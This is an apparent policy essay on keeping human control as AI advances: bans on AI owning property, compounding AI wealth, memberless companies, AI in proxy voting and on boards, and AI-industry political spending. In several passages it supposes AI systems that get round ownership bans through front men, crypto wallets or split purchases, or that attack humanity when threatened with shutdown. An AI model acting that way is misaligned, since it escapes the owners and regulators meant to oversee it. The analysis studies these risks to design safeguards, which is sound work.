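People's share of wealth would fall slowly at first, then quickly. If AI-owned wealth grew 20 percentage points a year faster than human-owned wealth, people would still own 93 percent of everything after a decade, and a legislator could reasonably consider AI ownership a minor issue. But 24 years later, people would own only 10 percent.

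Limiting how much AI systems may own at the start does little to preserve the human share of wealth. If they began with 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the human share would fall to half after about 35 years instead of 23. Under a complete ban, they would have no wealth to compound. This is the best argument for banning AI ownership altogether while that is still easy.

The model doesn't explain why AI-held wealth would grow faster. Greater skill at investing isn't enough, because people could hire the same AI systems to invest for them. A difference in spending is more plausible. If people and AI systems both earn 10 percent a year, but people spend half of their return while the systems reinvest everything, AI-held wealth grows 5 percentage points faster. People also die and divide their estates. A gap of 20 percentage points would require another cause, such as investments that only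 AI systems could make.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue more broadly against AI personhood, which they think would be unjustified and disastrous. They consider both whether AI systems deserve rights like those of humans and what would happen if the systems operated as legal persons, as companies do. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a coalition's statement of principles, also rejects AI personhood.

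### Whether AI systems would get rich at all

Davidson doubts that AI systems would accumulate much wealth. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that competition gives people no reason to let AI own capital. An investor who wants the benefits of AI can tell it to make as much money as possible and then never check on it. The investor still owns the money, and this doesn't slow the AI down. Firms that transferred their assets to AI would therefore have no advantage over firms that kept them.

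AI systems might instead save what they earn from working, but Davidson expects their pay to fall to the cost of running them, since anyone who buys more compute can create more AI workers. If an AI bookkeeper charged $3 an hour and cost $1 an hour to run, someone would start another that charged $2. Eventually the price would approach $1, leaving the AI nothing to save.

Davidson says that if AI systems still managed to earn more, governments could tax their income at over 50 percent and give the money to people. How well this would work depends on what people do with the money. Suppose AI-held wealth earns 25 percent a year, all of it reinvested, while people's wealth grows by 5 percent. A 50 percent tax on the AI systems' income cuts their growth to 12.5 percent, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 7.5. If people spend all the revenue, their share of total wealth falls to half after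 61 years instead of 23.

If households save all of the tax revenue, the human share of wealth falls gradually towards 62.5 percent. At that level, the revenue adds 7.5 percent a year to human wealth, which is enough to offset the faster growth of AI wealth. A tax can therefore protect people's share without a ban, provided that governments keep collecting it for decades and households are unusually thrifty.

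A ban would be politically easier to maintain at first because no wealthy AI systems would yet exist to oppose it. But Davidson's point about competition weakens the case for a ban, because if nothing pushes owners to give their assets away, they are unlikely to do so anyway. He acknowledges that people might grow fond of AI systems and want them to have their own money. He also sketches a darker scenario in which people support AI rights partly to justify letting AI systems pursue worthless projects. A ban would be more useful in these cases, although the people who wanted AI to own property could also vote to repeal it.

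### Property as a reason not to fight

A more direct objection is that a ban could make people less safe. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that people should give capable AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. They base this argument on human safety rather than AI welfare, and are concerned with AI systems that have goals people don't share and are capable enough to threaten people.

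They model the relationship between humans and AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. Each cell of the table lists the payoff to humans first, then the payoff to AI. The numbers are illustrative, since only their order matters.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
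| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans might attack by shutting the AI systems down or retraining them to have different goals, and the AI systems might attack by destroying humanity or permanently removing people from power. If the AI systems don't attack, humans get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI systems do attack, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI systems face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

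Salib and Goldstein think trade can change the game by making each side more valuable to the other alive. If peace also allows trade that gives each side another 0.5 every year, and both value a payoff next year at about 5 percent less than one today, endless trade is worth 0.5 / 0.05, or 10. This raises the value of peace from 3 to 13 for each side, while a successful attack is still worth 5.

Trade of this kind depends on property and contract rights. An AI system might agree to find flaws in a company's software in exchange for computing time for its own project. If it can't own the computing time or enforce the agreement, the company can take the work and keep the payment. An AI system that expects this has little reason to make the deal. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be harmed, like the protection the law gives some animals, would do much less good because it would offer neither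 side a continuing gain from the other's survival.

Trade doesn't guarantee peace. If humans expect AI to attack, they will attack too, because attacking gives them a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Property rights help only if each side also trusts the other to respect them, and a legislature that can grant these rights can also revoke them.

The gains from trade may also disappear. In this example, peace is the better choice only if trade is worth more than 0.1 a year to each side. In an economy like the one Restrepo models, people would have little to sell. Even if comparative advantage still left both sides something to gain from trade, an AI system strong enough to win a war might gain more by taking people's land and energy than by buying from them. The argument is most convincing for the period when AI systems are dangerous but still need people.

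AI-held wealth would also begin to compound in that period. Property rights might make an attack unattractive to AI systems in the first decade, but the wealth they built up could finance one in the third. Someone who accepts both arguments might let AI systems own limited amounts and tax the growth, or have a human trustee hold the systems' earnings and spend them as promised. The trustee arrangement would leave a smaller version of the original problem, because the AI system would have to trust the trustee.

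### If AI systems have interests

The argument from human safety doesn't depend on whether AI systems can feel anything. If they can, denying them all rights may also be wrong. Liebman warns that a programmer might create billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes, and that their suffering would be a moral atrocity if they lived mainly in servitude. But he also warns that if they had rights, companies or governments that controlled billions of these new persons could swing elections with their votes or use up resources to which the new persons were entitled. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed avoiding the dilemma by halting research that could produce sentient AI.

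Hoel and Aguirre think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. They add that even conscious frontier AI systems would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because the systems resemble swarms more than individuals. This resemblance is also a practical problem for property law. If a company runs 10,000 copies of a model and one of them earns $100, it is unclear whether that copy, all the copies or the model should own the money, or what should happen to the money when that copy stops running.

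In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem, objects mainly to the permanence of the state laws. None of the laws and bills he reviewed expires or requires anyone to look at new evidence. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests that Oklahoma could have made its ban lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Another option is a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed.

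An expiry date would answer part of the moral objection, but it would also give supporters of AI ownership a chance to end the ban each time it came up for renewal. A legislature concerned with human influence could reasonably treat property and welfare separately. It could ban AI systems from owning property without declaring, as the Ohio bill does, that they are not conscious. It could also forbid cruelty to them, just as the law protects dogs from cruelty even though dogs can't own property.

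Courts may settle some of these questions first. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a Utah court to strike down the state's law as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

### Companies with no people in them

Software might be able to control property without being a legal person by using a company that is one. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows something close to this. In his scenario, a person forms a limited liability company (LLC), which is a legal person separate from its owners (called members). She signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. Then she transfers money to the company and resigns as its only member. The company still owns the money,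 and the program decides how to use it.

Lawyers disagree about whether this works. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. Others, including Matthew Scherer, reject his reading, and no court appears to have decided the question. Bayern also describes a version in which two companies own each other, so that each has a member and neither has a human owner.

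Idaho's law would probably not prevent this, because it protects the legal status of companies and other business entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022, including LLCs. Liebman notes that the legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates. The Ohio bill would do better, since it forbids AI systems to serve as managers. But it assigns AI-held assets to a responsible "person", which it defines to include companies, so a company with no members could be the responsible person for the program that runs it.

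Trusts would give an AI less control over property. In a trust, a trustee holds title to property and must use it for someone else's benefit. Software can't be the trustee because it can't hold title, and it can't be an ordinary beneficiary because it can't enforce its rights. Many states allow trusts for a purpose, such as looking after a pet, and someone might set one up to keep a program running. A human or a company would still have to hold the assets, and a court could remove a trustee who misused them. The Uniform Trust Code, another model statute, limits most of these trusts to 21 years, although some states allow them to last longer.

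A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that manages shared money through software on a blockchain, usually by letting holders of digital tokens vote. Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as LLCs since 2021, including those managed by algorithms. A court may treat an unregistered DAO as an unincorporated association, as a federal court did in its 2023 ruling against Ooki DAO. An AI system that controlled most of the voting tokens could direct a DAO's money even though the law did not consider it a member.

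Legal ownership and actual control can differ more for cryptocurrency than for other assets. Whoever has a wallet's secret key can move the coins, and the network doesn't check whether the holder is a person. Under Ohio's bill, coins in a program's wallet would legally belong to the program's developer or operator. But if only the program had the key, a judge could award the coins to a human who had no way to collect them. It would be harder for the program to buy a power station or a warehouse with the coins, because sellers and land registries need a legal person to name as the new owner.

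### Finding a human owner

Legislators could close Bayern's route by requiring every LLC to have a human somewhere in its chain of ownership, and by dissolving those that don't. Companies owned only by each other would fail this test. Britain already requires each company to have at least one human director. Hoel and Aguirre recommend natural-person control and registration ("natural person" is the legal term for a human).

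To enforce such a rule, officials need to know who owns each company. The United States began to build a register of company owners under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021 to fight money laundering. Companies had to report the people who owned at least 25 percent or exercised substantial control. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. A memberless company formed in an American state would therefore not have to file a report.

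Britain's register is stricter and open to the public, and in November 2025 the government began to require directors and major owners to verify their identities. But a company may declare that nobody meets the threshold for significant control, which could be true of a business with ten equal shareholders and would also be true of a company with no human owners. Officials using a register to find AI-held assets would have to treat that declaration as a reason to investigate. A register designed for this purpose would also reduce privacy. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the public access to ownership registers, because it interfered too much with people's private lives.

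Banks provide a second check. American banks must identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company that opens an account, as well as one individual who controls it. A company without members has no owner to identify, but it must still name at least one human who controls it. How well such checks work depends on who carries them out. Researchers led by Michael Findley posed as customers and emailed thousands of company-formation firms around the world. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification.

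An AI system could also hire a human to pose as the owner. Suppose it controls $100 million that earns 10 percent a year, and pays a front man $100,000 to sign the forms. This costs only 1 percent of its income for the year. But the front man is now the legal owner, and if he keeps the $100 million, an AI system without legal rights can't sue him.

A legislature could use this weakness by making any agreement to hold property for an AI system unenforceable. The AI system would then have to pay the front man enough to keep him from taking the property. If he values future money as in the trading example, a front man holding $100 million would rather take it than receive an annual fee below $5 million, or 5 percent of the assets. Dividing the money among a thousand front men wouldn't help, since each would still need 5 percent of what he held. The fees would take half of the AI system's income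 and cancel a growth advantage of 5 percentage points a year.

Some front men would accept less out of loyalty or fear, and they could not steal from a wallet if only the program had the key. The method would work best for land, factories and shares, which a legal owner can sell. It would not affect a human owner who keeps all the profits and lets an AI system make every decision.

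## Human owners who leave decisions to AI

A ban on AI ownership keeps people as the legal owners of assets, but owners don't always decide what is done with them. Many gave up that control long before AI. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means classed 44 percent of America's 200 largest non-financial companies as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge the managers.

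The shareholder advocate Behar (2026) notes in *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism* that a share normally gives its owner the right to vote for directors, request information and raise concerns with management. People who own shares through a fund usually leave these rights to the fund.

### From a pension saver to the mill

Suppose a retired teacher in the mill town has $100,000 in a pension fund worth $50 billion. The fund owns 4 percent of the $10 billion company that owns the mill, so her share of that stake is worth $800. One AI system votes the fund's shares. Another runs most of the company and decides to stop supporting the town clinic she uses.

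The teacher can move her savings if her pension plan offers another fund, but the alternatives may vote in much the same way. Figures in EIN Presswire's *Say-on-Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* show that 16 large managers each backed 88 to 99 percent of the directors they voted on. American funds report their votes for the year to June by the end of August, so she may wait almost 14 months to learn about a vote. She can't reverse the vote by then, and moving her money would leave the same directors in charge of the mill.

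The fund's managers can do more, because they write its voting policy and can read and override the AI's recommendations. They can change a vote until the shareholders' meeting, but afterwards they usually have to wait a year for the next election of directors. They know little about the company beyond what it publishes, and a payment to one clinic is too small to be included.

The company's directors could save the clinic. Shareholders elect an American board but normally can't give it orders about spending. The directors can demand any record, replace the chief executive or withdraw the AI's authority. But they may meet only eight times a year and rely on reports that the AI prepares. If the clinic is one line in a long table of savings, they may approve the cut without noticing it.

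The few managers left at the mill can see the decision as it happens and could restore the payment the same day. They would find it harder to recover machinery that the AI sold last month, or to run the mill without the AI if nobody there has done so for ten years. The teacher has the strongest reason to object, but she knows less than anyone else involved and has the least power to change anything.

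### Why owning capital may not be enough

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people could own all the capital when AI begins to take over the economy and still lose control, even if peace and the rule of law survive. He compares these owners to the landed aristocracy, who owned most of the capital and dominated politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution but became minor figures within one or two centuries.

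Part of his explanation is that capital changed. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. AI could create new kinds of capital in the same way. Investing in everything might not be enough to keep up, because the fastest growth often happens in young companies that outsiders can't easily buy into. These companies may also need so little outside money that their founders keep control.

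Beren also expects independent AI agents to keep some of the value they create, because human owners won't know how much they could charge each agent for using their capital. These losses compound over rounds of investment. If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers each round, they hold half of the economy after 69 rounds. Beren guesses that established owners capture less than half of new value today. If they lost half of their share each round, they would have about 6 percent after four rounds.

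His last reason is that investors have little control over the companies they own. Managers focus on one company and know much more about it than investors, who divide their attention among many. Beren expects this problem to get worse when the managers are AI systems that are smarter and faster than the investors and better at coordinating with one another. People might therefore lose control of companies well before they stop owning them.

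Under an effective ban on AI ownership, the value that the original owners lost would go to other people. But the ban would do nothing about managers who know more than their investors.

Readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about its historical comparison. One objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, and another replied that most of the nobility is gone. Even if the first reader is right, rich heirs are weak evidence against Beren, who expects people to live better than they do now while losing relative power. Heirs who are rich but have no say in government fit that prediction quite well.

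### Whether owners would vote to keep control

The main reply to Beren is that shareholders and directors like having power and will vote to keep it. They don't need to coordinate, because each has a selfish reason to oppose losing it. They would also have better advice than the aristocrats did. A director could ask a truthful AI whether a proposed reorganisation would stop the board from overruling the company's software, and reject the plan if it would.

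Another LessWrong reader argued that truly aligned AI would eliminate the investors' disadvantage, because owners would have AI systems as capable as any manager working entirely for them. The reader compared this to aristocrats entering the Industrial Revolution with a share of the industrialists and workers loyal to them, in proportion to their capital.

This reply is strong for a family that owns half of a company and would gain a lot from considering its votes carefully, but it is much weaker for the retired teacher. Levine (2026) observes in *The AI Will Vote the Shares* that an investor with a diversified portfolio faces hundreds of votes a year, that almost none of them matter to her financially, and that her own vote is extremely unlikely to change a result. Suppose better directors would raise the value of the company that owns the mill by 5 percent, which is worth $40 to the teacher.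 If she has a one in a million chance of deciding the election, her vote is worth four thousandths of a cent, which is too little to give her a reason to ask for advice, even if the advice would be truthful.

Small investors behave much as this calculation suggests. In recent years, individual Americans have voted roughly 30 percent of the shares they own, compared with about 80 percent for institutions. Individuals' participation doesn't seem to have changed much. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that individuals owned 6 billion more shares in the 2026 season than a year earlier and voted 2 billion more.

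Owners who do vote rarely oppose management. Management's proposals received 95.6 percent support on average in 2025, according to *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Even unusually strong opposition may achieve little. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that about a third of the votes cast at Goldman Sachs in 2025 opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives. This was the bank's largest protest over pay, but holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote.

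Some companies want these missing votes to support their boards. In September 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, cleared a plan by ExxonMobil to let small investors sign a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. Investors can cancel the instruction, but those who forget about it will keep supporting the board.

High support for management may mean that shareholders are satisfied rather than powerless. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm that owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board by persuading large funds to vote for its candidates. Managers may behave better because they know they could lose such a vote.

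But Engine No. 1 could point to years of poor returns. A fund earning 20 percent a year from the mill would have little reason to vote against the AI system producing that profit, even as the system took over more decisions. Shareholder votes are therefore a better defence against incompetent managers than against very capable ones.

### AI in proxy voting

Fund managers have begun to use AI to help decide how to vote shares. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main proxy advisers, which research companies and recommend votes. In the United States, it replaced them with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first such move by a major asset manager.

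Accounts differ on how much JPMorgan's AI decides. Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* quotes an account in which the AI analyses data from more than 3,000 company meetings and gives recommendations to human portfolio managers. But *JP Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties with ISS and Glass Lewis*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes AI tools that JPMorgan will use to research companies and "make voting decisions". Wells Fargo's wealth management arm, which oversees about $2.5 trillion, also moved to its own voting policies, Ballotpedia reported. It uses AI to guide its votes, according to Paul, Weiss' *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* (2026).

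Using AI for proxy votes may take less control from people than it seems to, because many fund managers had already left these decisions to proxy advisers. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, complains that these advisers came to influence company policy without buying any shares. Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, admits that the agency's guidance encouraged this. If JPMorgan's portfolio managers read the AI's recommendations critically, they could have more control over their votes than before.

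People who only have to sign off on a voting system's recommendations may stop reading them, as often happens when people approve a machine's work. The design of the software would then matter more than anyone's judgement. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects that how developers train and calibrate these systems could determine who wins a contested vote, and that campaigners will argue about data and measurements instead of persuading people. If a system gave most weight to recent profits, a board that wanted to hand more authority to AI would only need to show that profits had risen.

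AI could also help small investors use their votes. Some funds offer pass-through voting, which lets investors direct the votes on their part of the fund's shares. Randall reports that more than 900 funds offered it by June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier, but only a little over 400,000 investors had enrolled. The retired teacher could give an AI representative her views on clinics and executive pay, and it could study hundreds of proposals for her at almost no cost. This would largely answer Levine's point about effort. But she would be relying on one AI system to tell her what another was doing, and if both ran on the same model, they might miss the same things.

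American regulators are also making it easier for funds not to exercise judgement. Under guidance the SEC issued on 2 December 2026, investment advisers remain responsible for their votes but can agree with clients not to vote, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). They can also agree to mirror voting, in which a fund copies the overall result among other shareholders. This saves money but increases the power of shareholders who still decide how to vote. If funds with 60 percent of a company's shares mirror the rest, anyone who controls just over 20 percent can win every vote.

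### An AI director in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has given a seat on its board to SKAI, an AI system that joined on 26 September 2025. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) calls SKAI a digital independent member with voting rights and says it analyses documents including the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's website still listed SKAI as a director in August 2026.

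SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its appointment and the end of the year, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The board has eight members, including SKAI, and decides by simple majority. If all seven humans vote, SKAI's vote can affect the outcome only by turning a four-to-three majority into a tie. Its analysis could matter much more than its vote if the other directors rely on it.

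The appointment may also conflict with Kazakh law. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that the country's company law allows only natural persons to be directors and forbids them to delegate their duties. In reply to a shareholders' association, the fund cited a special law that lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov notes that this law does not determine who is eligible to be a director.

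People have to upload SKAI's documents and set up its participation in meetings. They may also have to sign its ballots, since the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting. Ospanov thinks a court could treat this help as illegal delegation. But only a shareholder, or a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, can challenge it on these grounds. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. A country can therefore require human directors and still have nobody with both the right and the motive to enforce the rule.

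International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, took a more cautious approach by making an AI system called Aiden Insight a board observer. The system follows discussions and offers analysis but doesn't replace a director.

### Rules that would tie control to ownership

Laws requiring human directors are common. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. Officials can check compliance by reading a list of names, but the people listed may not make the decisions. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 people, held thousands of directorships in companies they mostly knew nothing about. An AI-run company could hire similar directors to approve whatever the software proposed. Limiting how many boards one person may join would make this more expensive, but a director with only one seat can still approve proposals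 without reading them.

A law could also list decisions that a board may not leave to AI. Samruk-Kazyna's governing law is a partial model because it reserves certain large decisions for the board, such as borrowing an amount equal to 1 percent or more of the fund's equity. For the mill, the list might include selling a factory, issuing shares and giving the AI more authority. An AI system could get around a spending threshold by splitting up a transaction. If directors must approve any purchase above $10 million, it could make 50 purchases of $9.9 million and spend $495 million without asking them. Legislators could prevent this by applying the threshold to the total of related purchases over a year.

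Requiring humans to vote fund shares would cost large managers little. Vanguard, which manages trillions of dollars, voted on 22,026 director elections in the year to June 2025. If an employee spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 3,700 hours, or three full-time staff. At an hour each, it would take 14 staff. A small fund with shares in the same companies would need just as many people. It might choose not to vote instead, so the rule could leave even fewer owners with any say.

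A proposed rule would also require companies to disclose how much money AI spends without human approval. Shareholders have shown interest in similar disclosures. Proposals for companies to disclose their political spending won a record average of 42 percent support in 2026, according to Randall. The rule would at least let the mill's directors see that AI had decided, say, 85 percent of the budget. The company could easily lower that figure by having an employee approve payments in batches of a thousand, so the report would also need to show how long people spent on approvals.

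Finally, a law could let owners take back authority from AI at any time, and forbid contracts that penalise them for doing so. British shareholders already have a comparable power over directors, whom a simple majority can remove before their terms end. But the mill's owners can use this power only if somebody else can run the mill. Keeping 12 trained people on the payroll at $100,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year, or 2 percent of profits if the mill earned $60 million. Switching off the AI for a day each quarter would test whether the staff had kept their skills.

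### Slower firms and a few powerful owners

Companies would resist these rules mainly because human decisions take time. Suppose one paper manufacturer lets AI set its prices, while a rival waits two days for a manager to approve each change. The first company will probably take its rival's customers. If this happens throughout the economy, the surviving companies will be the ones whose owners interfere least.

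This argument is weaker for decisions that are already slow. A merger takes months, so a two-day review adds little delay. A company could also let AI set prices while its directors decide once a year how much authority the AI should have. The owners don't have to approve every sale to remain in charge, but they have to notice when thousands of small decisions are changing the company in ways they wouldn't have chosen. Beren thinks regulation is most useful for blocking this gradual growth of autonomy, and suggests requiring systems that humans can audit and control.

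Even rules that worked perfectly would give control mainly to the rich, because shareholders vote by the share rather than by the person. In 2025, according to the Federal Reserve, the richest 1 percent of American households held about half of all corporate shares and mutual fund holdings, the richest tenth held close to 90 percent, and the poorer half held about 1 percent. These figures exclude workplace pension accounts, which spread ownership somewhat more widely but usually leave the voting to fund managers. Some founders have even more control because their shares carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns less than a fifth of Meta's shares but has a majority of the votes.

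AI might worsen this inequality or preserve it. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, notes that rich people tend to save more of their income and earn higher returns, which concentrates capital further while this continues. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a different argument, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return. The distribution of wealth then stays roughly as it was when AI took over all the work, and nobody can rise by working or starting a business. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that this could produce a permanent ruling caste with less reason to care about everyone else.

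Universal Basic Capital would spread the votes more widely. Suppose a public fund acquired 10 percent of every American shareholder's holdings and gave each citizen an equal stake. The poorer half's share of the stock market would rise from 1 percent to 5.9 percent, with 0.9 percent from the shares they kept and 5 percent from the fund. They would gain a lot but still have little influence over companies. If the government voted the fund's shares on their behalf, they would have even less, and officials would control a tenth of the votes in every large company.

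## Limits on lobbying and political money

A company that dislikes a rule can pay to change it instead of breaking it. In the earlier example, the law requiring the paper mill to keep 200 workers cost the mill $10 million a year, so five years without the law would save it $50 million. If spending $2 million on lobbying and campaigns raised the chance of repeal by 10 percentage points, the expected savings would be $5 million. Such spending is usually legal, unlike evasion, and other companies that want the rule repealed may share the cost.

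Some proposals to limit this kind of influence restrict the money that AI companies and their owners spend to shape policy. Others restrict AI systems that write letters, comments and briefings to officials, whoever uses them.

### What the AI industry spent in 2026

The largest political network in AI is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 and supports a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It passes most of its money to two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks federal filings, the network has raised $80.8 million for the 2026 elections and spent $37.3 million for and against candidates. About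 $75 million of the money raised came from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

The main opposing network, Public First, supports stricter regulation. Its partisan committees spent $26.8 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which counts filings up to 11 November. Much of the network's funding also comes from an AI company, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the nonprofit at its centre, Public First Action. That was half of the $80 million the group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) points out that Anthropic barred the use of its money in elections. But a restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly by paying for staff and issue advertising that other donors would otherwise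 have to fund.

Other counts of the two networks' spending are higher. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports more than $63 million for Public First, by that group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Some of the difference is spending left out of totals for congressional candidates, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Other totals are too high because they count the same money twice. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that Leading the Future's lead committee had paid out about $52 million by 14 October, but $47 million of that went to other committees.

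The two sides spent more on Alex Bores, who proposed the AI dividend, than on any other candidate. Public First's side spent $15 million to support him in a New York primary, which he lost, and Leading the Future's side spent $8.2 million to oppose him.

These sums are small for American elections. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* counts almost $4 billion of outside spending in the year's congressional races, so the two networks' share was under 2 percent. NDTV Profit reports that Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million. The AI totals exclude his spending, although his company SpaceX owns an AI developer. But the industry could easily afford to spend more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. One hundredth of 1 percent of $1 trillion is $100 million, more than either network's reported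 spending on the elections.

Companies also lobby between elections. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each, up from $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic in 2024. These figures cover every issue a company lobbies on, so Meta's includes much spending that has little to do with AI. Federal lobbying by all groups totaled about $4.4 billion in 2024.

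The effect of this money on policy is hard to measure, but there is good evidence that donors get better access. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), an activist group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its supporters. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the request described the supporters as donors rather than local constituents.

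### What American courts allow

In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress may limit how much someone gives to a candidate, because a large gift might buy a favour, but not how much someone spends independently to support that candidate. Citizens United v. FEC (2010) gave companies and unions the same freedom to spend independently. Later that year, a federal appeals court made super PACs possible by reasoning that if independent spending does not corrupt politicians, neither do gifts to groups that only spend independently. Companies still may not give money directly to federal candidates.

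Courts accept these limits mainly as a way to prevent corruption or its appearance. In Buckley, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to give others a stronger voice by comparison. That ruling is a problem for people worried about gradual disempowerment, who fear that companies could drown out ordinary people without bribing anyone. A legislature that justified a spending limit on those grounds would risk having the courts strike it down.

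In 2024, Maine's voters tried to work within the corruption rule by approving a $5,000 limit on contributions to super PACs, on the theory that a donor can bribe a politician through an independent group as well as directly. A federal judge blocked the limit in July 2025. Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the whole framework, which would require either a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment. An amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and approval by 38 states.

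### Following the money

Disclosure rules are much less vulnerable to legal challenge, since eight of the nine justices in Citizens United upheld them. Super PACs must already name their donors. But a nonprofit can collect money from people it doesn't name and pass it to a super PAC, which lists only the nonprofit. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action moved at least $5.5 million this way, and calls it ironic that a group campaigning for transparency hides its donors.

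Companies can serve the same purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Arizona's voters approved a stronger rule in 2022, which requires groups that spend heavily on campaign advertising to trace large donations back to the person or business that originally earned the money, however many organisations it has passed through. Bills in Congress would also require political nonprofits to disclose more of their donors, but none has become law. Any such rule needs an enforcer, and in May 2025 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) fell below the four members it needs to take most enforcement decisions, which left it unable to fine anyone while the AI networks were forming.

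Even with full disclosure, voters learn only who paid. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the same network praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's advertisements often avoid AI and focus on subjects such as immigration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A viewer who sees the name "American Mission" at the end has little reason to connect the advertisement with AI. Requiring the group to name its three largest original donors in the advertisement would help more than a filing that few voters will read.

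Political parties can also set conditions that a government couldn't. In November 2026 the Democratic National Committee said that presidential candidates who want to join its 2028 debates must promise to denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and political nonprofits, Libnanews reports. The party can't stop the advertisements, and the rule doesn't cover those that discuss only policy.

### Contractors, former officials and public funds

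Federal law bans government contractors from making political contributions, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2015 for gifts to candidates and parties. The ban targets a plausible form of corruption, in which a company pays for the election of the people who award its contracts. It matters for AI because several leading developers have sold their models to the government.

The ban is easy to avoid, though, because it applies only to the company that holds the contract. Its executives may still give their own money, as Brockman did, and a parent company may be able to give if only its subsidiary has a contract. Penalties have also been low. The FEC fined Suffolk Construction $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC while it was a contractor. A company willing to pay $234,000 for the influence loses nothing by breaking this rule, even if it is certain to be caught. Congress could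 extend the ban to parent companies and senior executives, but courts would probably scrutinize a rule more closely if it restricted individuals who have no contract.

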